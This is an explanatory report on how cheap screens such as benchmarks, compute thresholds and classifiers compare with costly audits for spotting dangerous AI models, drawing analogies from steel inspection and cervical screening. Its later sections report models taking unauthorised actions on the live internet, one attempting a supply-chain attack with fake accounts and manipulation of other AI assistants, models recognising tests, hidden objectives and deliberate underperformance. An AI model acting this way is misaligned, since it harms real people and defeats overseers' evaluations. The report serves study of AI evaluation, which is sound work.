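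Cheap and costly tests agreed fairly well in October 2026. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Their index scores were also close, at 166 for Astra and 164 for Fable (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

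A month later, Epoch tested their successors. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the two models again roughly tied at the top of the index. But when Epoch graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee.

Suppose a developer had tested only GPT-6.2 Astra by hand and concluded that its index score corresponds to about 65% on real tasks. If the developer had then set a cut-off by assuming that other models with that score would do about as well, it would have badly underestimated Fable 5.2. A cut-off calibrated on one family of models may therefore be too lenient for another.

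An average can also hide differences between subjects. According to Lee, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering to Fable 5.1's 167. If the main concern is a skill that depends on programming, the overall ranking puts the two models in the wrong order.

The 17-point gap is less precise than it looks. If the November test had 11 tasks, as the October one did, a 17-point difference in the average equals slightly less than two whole tasks. Epoch's tasks also aren't dangerous, so the comparison gives only indirect evidence about screens for dangerous abilities. It does show that two models with nearly the same benchmark score can perform considerably differently on these tasks.

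### Biology benchmarks and the laboratory

A comparison from biology is closer to what developers worry about. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. If such scores translated directly into practical help, a beginner with a good model should do much better in a laboratory than a beginner without one.

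The 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues (a different Hong from the one at Epoch) tested this. The researchers randomly gave 77 beginners the internet and leading AI models, chosen for their scores on biology benchmarks, with safety classifiers switched off. Another 76 beginners got the internet alone. The main outcome was how many people in each group completed three core tasks (growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

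A trial of beginners doing biology tasks on a computer falls in between. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so the beginners often didn't make full use of the models' abilities.

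| Test | Compared with | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, on protocols and troubleshooting | PhD-level experts | The model does better |
| Beginner with AI, at a computer | Beginner with internet only | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Beginner with AI, in a laboratory | Beginner with internet only | 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

The laboratory figure in the table pools all five tasks in the trial. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The two trials measured different things, so dividing one ratio by the other would not mean much. Still, the benefit seems considerably smaller in the laboratory than on the computer.

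Beginners with AI were still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they finished about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went worse, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial was too small to establish that the biology benchmarks had raised a false alarm, because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing them, raising the share from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. A costly test that can't reliably detect an effect can be a poor check on a cheap one.

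Expert forecasts did poorly too. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, and both figures were far too high. But their forecasts implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just within the pooled analysis's range for the core tasks (0.69 to 2.35). The trial is therefore better evidence of how hard the work is for beginners than of whether the forecasters overestimated AI.

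The trial also can't show how a given benchmark score translates into laboratory success, because participants could switch freely between models and there is only one combined result. Researchers would have to test models separately to learn whether one that scores 60% on a virology test helps a beginner more than one that scores 40%. A developer can reasonably cite the trial as evidence that high scores don't guarantee much practical help. But the trial used models from 2025, so it isn't evidence that a much stronger model in 2026 is safe.

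### An early warning about Astra

In cybersecurity, an early assessment held up. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its "Critical" threshold. It based this on expert judgement and a few days of internal evaluations. OpenAI tightened security at once and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. In September, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

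OpenAI drew that conclusion itself. The independent evidence came on 1 December, in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it has no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

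GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated one level lower, at "High", failed every time. The institute said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. As of April, the best result on the institute's earlier, weakly defended network was three successes in ten attempts, by Claude Mythos Preview.

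OpenAI's ratings therefore put the three models in the right order, although two of them are closely related and can't really count as separate cases. Sol's failures give at least one example of a model that OpenAI rated below Critical and that then did worse on a harder test, but one example doesn't tell us how often such ratings are too low. OpenAI had underestimated a different model only weeks before its warning about Astra, and the break-in at Hugging Face was the result.

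The Zero Energy test also has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network, that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to well-defended real systems, which a simulation without defenders only approximates.

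Zero Energy was expensive to build but is now cheap to use. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a dozen runs would cost about $2,000. The institute could easily use it to screen every new leading model. But it may not be informative for long, because two models already succeed every time. The success rate can't show whether the next model is more dangerous, although the time and cost of each run still might.

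Results can also change between versions of one model. The AI Security Institute later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which did better than the version tested earlier and completed both of the institute's test networks. An accurate test of an early version may therefore still underestimate the model that customers get.

### Training compute as a screen

The cheapest screen is the amount of computation used to train a model, which can be assessed without running the model. Several laws use this measure, on the theory that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original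 training.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo argued that laws like these rely too heavily on the assumption that more advanced models will come from bigger pretraining runs. Caputo saw growing evidence that pretraining was running into limits and that companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. The curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show pretraining still improving, so the claim about limits has held up poorly. But the wider point, that capability can grow without a matching growth in training compute, looks stronger than it did in 2025.

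In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and in many cases far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Some of the most capable models in the world would therefore fall below California's 10^26 threshold for frontier models, though all those above 10^25 would still exceed the European threshold.

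Anthropic didn't say which models these were. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes training after pretraining, and worries that it undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply points out that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If they did, the California threshold may still cover the models that matter most for now.

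It would not do so indefinitely. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. If a certain level of ability takes C operations today, it will then take C/6^t operations after t years. For an ability that first required 10^26 operations, this gives:

| Years later | Operations for the same ability |
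|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At this rate, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold, the gap between the Californian and European thresholds, in about 15 months. The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year since then, a developer could now match a model trained then with 10^25 operations by using roughly 1.5 × 10^23. To keep covering models of the same ability, legislators would have to lower the threshold by five-sixths every year.

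The sixfold figure is uncertain, partly because developers may tune newer models to do well on the benchmarks behind it. But a slower rate would only delay the problem. If efficiency tripled each year, the computing needed for a given capability would still fall tenfold in about 25 months. As long as developers also use more computing every year, the leading models will keep crossing a fixed computing threshold, and nobody will notice that the seemingly weaker models below it have become as capable as last year's leaders.

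Anthropic's old fourfold trigger avoided this by counting efficiency gains as extra computation. A law could do something similar by lowering its threshold on a schedule. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried predicting the abilities of AI agents from release dates as well as from compute. A falling threshold would in effect use both.

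### Why compute can still be useful

Compute has advantages that benchmarks lack. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, so a regulator can require tests in advance. The figure doesn't depend on how well testers prompt the model, and a model can't change it by behaving differently when it detects a test. A compute threshold also excludes almost all of the roughly two million models on Hugging Face at almost no cost.

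If crossing the threshold means only that the developer must run tests and report on them, a false alarm does fairly little harm, and the threshold can be low enough to catch nearly every model of concern. The case for a threshold is much weaker if everyone treats models below it as safe. The AI Act partly guards against this by allowing the European Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. But somebody still has to notice that model, which requires a second source of information, such as a benchmark.

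Pretraining loss might be a better early signal than compute. It measures how badly a model predicts text, so it reflects better methods as well as more computation, and developers already track it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

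But loss doesn't measure the effects of the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different skills when they are released. According to 机器之心, an unreleased Anthropic model from November had both a sharply lower loss and a much higher score on the company's general measure of ability than earlier models. This result is encouraging, but it compares two cheap tests and doesn't show what an expert audit would find.

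### Two-stage classifiers

After release, developers also use cheap tests to decide which individual conversations get a more expensive one. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent describes a two-stage monitor for biological misuse. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether their content is dangerous. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra, announced with the August 2026 warning, also has stages. Automated monitors read the model's chain of thought and can trigger a security response to review and interrupt what the model is doing.

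Engineers usually call the sensitivity of such a classifier its *recall*. The second stage can't catch a message that the first has cleared, so if the first stage has a recall of 95%, the monitor's overall recall can't exceed 95%. The same limit applies when a benchmark decides which models get an expert audit.

A developer can measure recall more precisely for messages than for models. Testers can write or collect 1,000 dangerous requests, send them through the system and count how many it catches. If it catches 900, the 95% interval for its recall is about 88% to 92%. If a model screen caught nine of ten dangerous models, the interval would run from about 55% to almost 100%. A developer that releases four models a year, of which one in ten is dangerous, would need 25 years to produce those ten.

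The right answer is also much easier to establish for a message than for a model. An expert can often tell within minutes whether a reply would help somebody make a pathogen, whereas the laboratory trial took eight weeks and still left the answer unclear for a whole generation of models. If the classifier proves too lenient, the developer can adjust it and repeat the test the same day.

Even with a high volume of messages, the first stage's misses can be hard to measure. If one message in 100,000 is dangerous and the first stage catches 95% of those, about one in two million of the messages it passes is dangerous. Reviewers who read a random sample of ordinary traffic would hardly ever find one. Developers therefore rely heavily on requests their own testers write, and the recall they measure applies to real attackers only to the extent that those attackers use similar methods.

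## What do cheap AI tests systematically miss?

A cheap test can miss dangerous models however often testers repeat it. For example, it may set a limit that is too low for the hardest tasks, or omit a situation that nobody thought to include. Some of these problems can also cause a costly audit to miss dangerous models.

### Stopping a model too early

An automated test usually limits how many tokens a model can use on a task, because tokens cost money. A model that runs out of tokens just before it finds the answer gets the same score as one that made no progress.

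In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how the size of the token budget affects leading models' performance. For about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks, the models needed at least 10 million tokens to succeed, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On two public software-engineering benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. One of AISI's practice networks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through, and no model did so with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

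A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. In cybersecurity and software engineering, a task that takes a skilled person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A small budget is therefore enough for short tasks but cuts off long ones, which may well matter most in a serious cyberattack.

The institute also estimated the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete at least 80% of the time. For the best models, this was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so progress over the past year looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

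This is a problem for a developer who uses benchmarks to decide whether a new model is much better than the last one experts studied. Suppose that on a small budget the old model can handle one-hour tasks and the new model 90-minute tasks, while on a large budget they can handle three-hour and ten-hour tasks, respectively. A test on the small budget would show only a modest improvement, but an attacker with the large budget could use the new model for tasks more than three times as long as the old model could handle.

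Extra tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI finds that a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A technician who has etched a steel specimen too lightly can usually see this under the microscope and etch it again, but an evaluator can't tell from a single low score whether more tokens would have raised it.

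### Failures too rare for a small test

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 uses on average. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of producing such an answer, yet 10 million uses would produce about 100. Testers would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If they saw no failures in 1,000 prompts, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which would still allow up to about 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

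Metallographers estimate the size of the largest inclusion in a steel from the smaller ones they find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies a similar method to prompts that have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer.

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the bad outcome the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by sending the prompt many times. For one exact wording of a dangerous answer, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word, which takes much less computation. A prompt that works once in 10,000 tries is far more worrying than one that works once in a billion, but both will almost certainly look safe in an ordinary pass-or-fail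 test that tries each prompt once.

The forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Draw a straight line through the points and extend it to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000.

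The straight line comes from assuming a Gumbel tail, as Murakami did for inclusions. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts typically works once in 10^6 tries, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the forecast, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again.

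| Number of prompts | Exponent | How often the most dangerous prompt works | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A thousand prompts that all looked safe when testers tried them once could therefore still give warning of a prompt that works fairly often.

Even without such a prompt, small risks add up. If attackers send 100,000 different prompts and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

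Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the most dangerous prompt was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the most dangerous ones.

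But 28% of the forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten, and some of those misses must have been very large, because the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and an error of that size matters less when the true probability is one in a billion than when it is one in a hundred.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information, instead of looking for one exact wording. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most dangerous prompt would work on more than half of tries. It did less well at dividing a budget between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. It chose the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner.

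Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They asked multiple-choice questions while varying the system prompt, the instructions that set a model up for a particular job. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error rose to 14 points on the questions where a developer would most need a forecast, those where no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

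The main weakness is the assumption that later prompts will resemble the test prompts. Attackers change their methods when a model refuses, and customers find new uses for it. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 10 million uses is a ten-thousandfold increase.

A rare failure can also be in a place that nobody searches. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought the models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts quickly, and that the agent missed a set from tests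 that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have found it, just as examining a steel sample more closely would not reveal a defect elsewhere in the steel.

### Getting it right once

Many benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model has to be right every time. It uses 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that need the same skill.

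Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated the chance that a model would get 16 out of 16 if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The last column below shows what that chance would be if each model's errors were spread evenly and at random over all the questions.

| Model | One try | 16 out of 16 | 16 out of 16 with random errors |
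|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

Astra and Opus differ by less than 7 percentage points on a single try but by 29 points when they have to be right 16 times. A developer who looked only at the usual single-try score would think the two models were fairly similar.

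All four models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question can show that a model answers it inconsistently, but not how the model would do on questions the test leaves out.

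The variants show how easily a test can omit the question that would reveal a weakness. When one of the 12 best models made errors in a family of four questions, they were all on the same question in 61% to 85% of families, depending on the model. A screen that used one randomly chosen question from such a family would miss the weakness three times in four, however often it repeated that question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

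These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the original questions in the final set correctly.

Inconsistency can also make a test understate a dangerous ability, because an attacker needs only one success. If a model can carry out a certain attack on one try in five, a single test will miss the ability 80% of the time, but an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Expert red-teamers who try each scenario only once can miss an unreliable ability too. Metallographers don't have this problem, since a polished section shows the same inclusions every time they look at it.

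### Behaviour that depends on the setting

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, asking several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute found that in 10 of those runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 such actions, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

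Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, as it normally did at the time. The model ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's general releases.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. According to AISI (2026), the attempt did no real-world harm.

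In this setting, the behaviour wasn't rare. If Mythos 5 does something like this in 9 of every 43 runs, ten runs have about a 90% chance of showing it at least once. But even a million questions about cybersecurity ethics might not reveal it, because they don't give the model a long, difficult hacking task and an internet connection.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how closely a model's answers match its behaviour. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record of the work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns with a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

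After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. After 16, it still went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Asking the models directly is much cheaper than testing their behaviour, but a developer who screened them that way would have cleared all six. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

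One possible explanation is that safety training carries over better to direct questions than to long, hard tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues say that checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Testers can simulate a setting once they know it matters. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested the model in cybersecurity simulations where it could attempt the same sort of attack without reaching anyone real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI designed this test after the July incident, so the result shows that a simulation can catch a known problem but is less informative about problems nobody has come across yet.

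A model's safety can also depend on whether it works alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent, even when each agent has had safety training. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, so the same model may be safe in one company's team and unsafe in another's.

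Teams of agents can also be more capable than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* cites research from 2024 in which teams exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities substantially more often than single agents did. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time would miss both effects.

Engineers have a similar difficulty with steel, since some steels are tough at room temperature and brittle in the cold. But they know that temperature matters, so they can test a steel at the lowest temperature it will be used at. Nobody has a complete list of the settings that matter for an AI model.

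### Causes inside the model

Testers can sometimes see a model's odd behaviour without working out its cause. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to give whatever answers it had learned would score well with a *reward model*, a system that grades a model's answers during training. The researchers had first taught it about made-up flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model then added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. A tester might notice this and other odd habits without realising that they had a common cause.

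Three of the teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

One team's failure is weak evidence of how often outside testers would fail. The other teams also had both the model's weights and its training data, and the data may have helped them as much as the weights did, because it included documents describing the made-up flaws. Still, an automated benchmark has the same kind of access as the unsuccessful team, and so do many expert red-teamers. Paying for experts doesn't remove this limitation unless they can also look inside the model or at how its developer trained it.

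Sending a model more messages may not reveal its objective, just as examining more sections of the embrittled duplex steel vessel under the same light microscope would not have revealed its fault.

A later experiment, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), was less encouraging about examining models' internal activity. One team trained several models, some of which deliberately did worse on a test than they could, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Examining internal activity was more promising than studying the models' answers, but it also led to mistakes. A little further training on the test's tasks brought out the underperforming models' full ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

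In both experiments, the researchers planted the fault themselves. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training could be easier to find, because nobody has tried to hide it, or harder, because the auditors don't know there is anything to look for.

### When the model recognises the test

AI models can recognise that they are being tested, which already makes results harder to interpret and has no equivalent in metallography. In the replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the seven models that never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues read its transcripts and think some of the improvement over earlier Claude models may have come from Opus 5.5 reasoning more often that someone might be testing its alignment. To the extent that they are right, its clean result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay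 results because it recognised the simulations too often for them to be confident in any conclusion.

A model doesn't always become more careful when it believes it is being tested. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that the real maintainer was simulated, and used this to justify continuing the attack. One of its reasons was that the maintainer's project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, which it often took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. But human programmers who use such assistants have these files too. In these experiments, models that suspected a test of their alignment generally held back, while a model that thought it was attacking fake targets in a hacking exercise could use that as a reason to go ahead.

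Testers can't ignore an attack just because the model said it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is much less informative.

A model may also recognise a costly audit as a test. With more time and money, experts can build a more realistic scenario, but a longer scenario gives the model more chances to notice something artificial. The Mythos 5 replays were detailed, expert-led work with full access to each model's chain of thought, but the researchers still could not draw conclusions about GPT-6 Astra from them.

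Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down what is influencing it. In the replays, between 11% and 57% of a model's attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. The reasoning a model does write down can also mislead. After an earlier incident, Anthropic concluded that one of its automated monitors would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

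If some dangerous models recognise both the screen and the audit and behave well in them, both tests will miss those models, and judging the screen against the audit will overstate the screen's sensitivity. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and 2 of those 5 behave well in both tests because they recognise them. If the screen and the audit each flag the other 3 and nothing else, they agree on all 100 models. A developer who treated the audit as the truth would calculate the screen's sensitivity as 100%, when it is actually 60%.

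## How can the errors of a cheap first test be found and limited?

If a developer audits only the models its screen flags, every dangerous model the auditors find will be one that the screen caught, so the screen's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. This is the most extreme form of verification bias, which is common in medicine, where doctors seldom order a biopsy for someone with a normal test result. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

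The remedy is to audit some of the models that passed, and to choose them at random.

### Auditing a sample of the models that passed

Suppose a screen flags 23 of 100 models. Experts audit all 23, plus 11 of the 77 that passed.

| | Models | Audited | Found dangerous | Estimated dangerous in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 23 | 4 | 4 |
| Passed | 77 | 11 | 1 | 7 |

The screen caught an estimated 4 of 11 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 36%. The experts audited only one in seven of the models that passed the screen, so the one dangerous model they found there represents about seven. Without this correction, the estimate from the audited models would be 4 out of 5, or 80%.

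Specificity changes in the opposite direction. The screen passed 10 of the 29 sound models that the experts audited (34%), but an estimated 70 of all 89 sound models (79%). A developer who used the uncorrected figures would think the screen caught most dangerous models and raised far too many false alarms. The developer might then loosen the screen, which already misses most dangerous models.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. If the screen flags n₁ models and passes n₂, and auditors find that a share f₁ of the flagged models they examine and a share f₂ of the passed ones are dangerous, then

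sensitivity = n₁f₁ / (n₁f₁ + n₂f₂).

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a medical example with 500 imaginary patients. Correcting for verification bias lowers the test's sensitivity from 91% to 57% and raises its specificity from 58% to 91%.

However, the corrected figure can be very imprecise. The estimated sensitivity would have been 100% if the 11 audits had found no dangerous model, and 22% if they had found two. They found one, which shows that the screen misses dangerous models, but the 77 models that passed could plausibly include anywhere from 1 to 30 of them (a 95% interval). That puts the sensitivity between 12% and 80%.

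A bigger study doesn't necessarily give a more precise estimate, because precision depends mainly on how many misses the auditors find. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening 5,000 people, 10% of whom also got the definitive test. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The true value was 0.75, but the corrected estimates mostly ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people who all got the definitive test would have been about as precise. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test. The test's corrected sensitivity was reported as 100% because the study had found no misses, but a single miss would have reduced the figure to 70%.

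Even if experts audit 30 randomly chosen models from a large group that passed the first test and find no dangerous ones, up to nearly 10% of the group could still be dangerous (with 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 clean audits, which would cost $120 million at $400,000 each.

Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records for research on how to evaluate AI in foreign policy. Their keyword screen selected 1,370 records for closer review, and they identified 12 relevant papers. To look for misses, they checked 500 records that the screen would have excluded and found no relevant papers. If those 500 were a random sample, the roughly 78,600 excluded records could include as many as 470 relevant papers, about 40 times as many as they found. The real number is probably far lower, but the sample alone can't show that.

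The correction also assumes that only the screen's result affected which models got an audit. If experts choose 11 models because something about them looks odd, a dangerous one among them doesn't represent seven dangerous models. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* makes the same point about doctors who refer patients for reasons other than the test result. Developers should still audit models that look odd, but keep those results separate from the random sample's results.

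A developer with only four important models a year can't learn much this way. If the screen flags three of them, only one is left to sample. The developer would do better to audit all four, or to pool its results with other developers that use the same screen.

### Rechecking cervical smears

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require laboratories to have a second qualified person review at least 10% of the cervical smear cases that ordinary screeners judge negative. The laboratory must select cases at random, but also include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. It can't report the results of the selected cases until the review is complete.

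If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the rule also requires the laboratory to review all her negative smears from the previous five years that it still has. Similarly, if an audit finds that an AI model is dangerous, the developer could re-examine earlier models in the same family that passed the screen. The developer might learn more than the laboratory does, since it can run an old model again with better prompts or a larger token budget.

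But a recheck can miss errors too. *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009) reports that most laboratories that measured their sensitivity by rechecking put it well above 95%, while large blinded studies put it at around 80%. The rechecks failed to catch most of the abnormal slides that the first reading had missed. In an earlier trial, rechecking caught only 30% of the missed smears when even slight abnormalities counted, and none when only more serious ones did. A laboratory that rechecks only negative slides can't measure how often the recheck fails, because none of those slides are known to be abnormal.

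Renshaw and colleagues instead used a quick look at every slide *before* the full examination. One person spent 45 to 90 seconds on the slide, and then another examined it fully without knowing the first person's result. They judged the quick look by the share of confirmed abnormal slides it caught. If it caught half of them, including three that the full examination had missed, the full examination had probably missed about six. Over 51,792 smears, this method put the laboratory's sensitivity at 85% to 88%, with individual screeners ranging from 64% to 100%.

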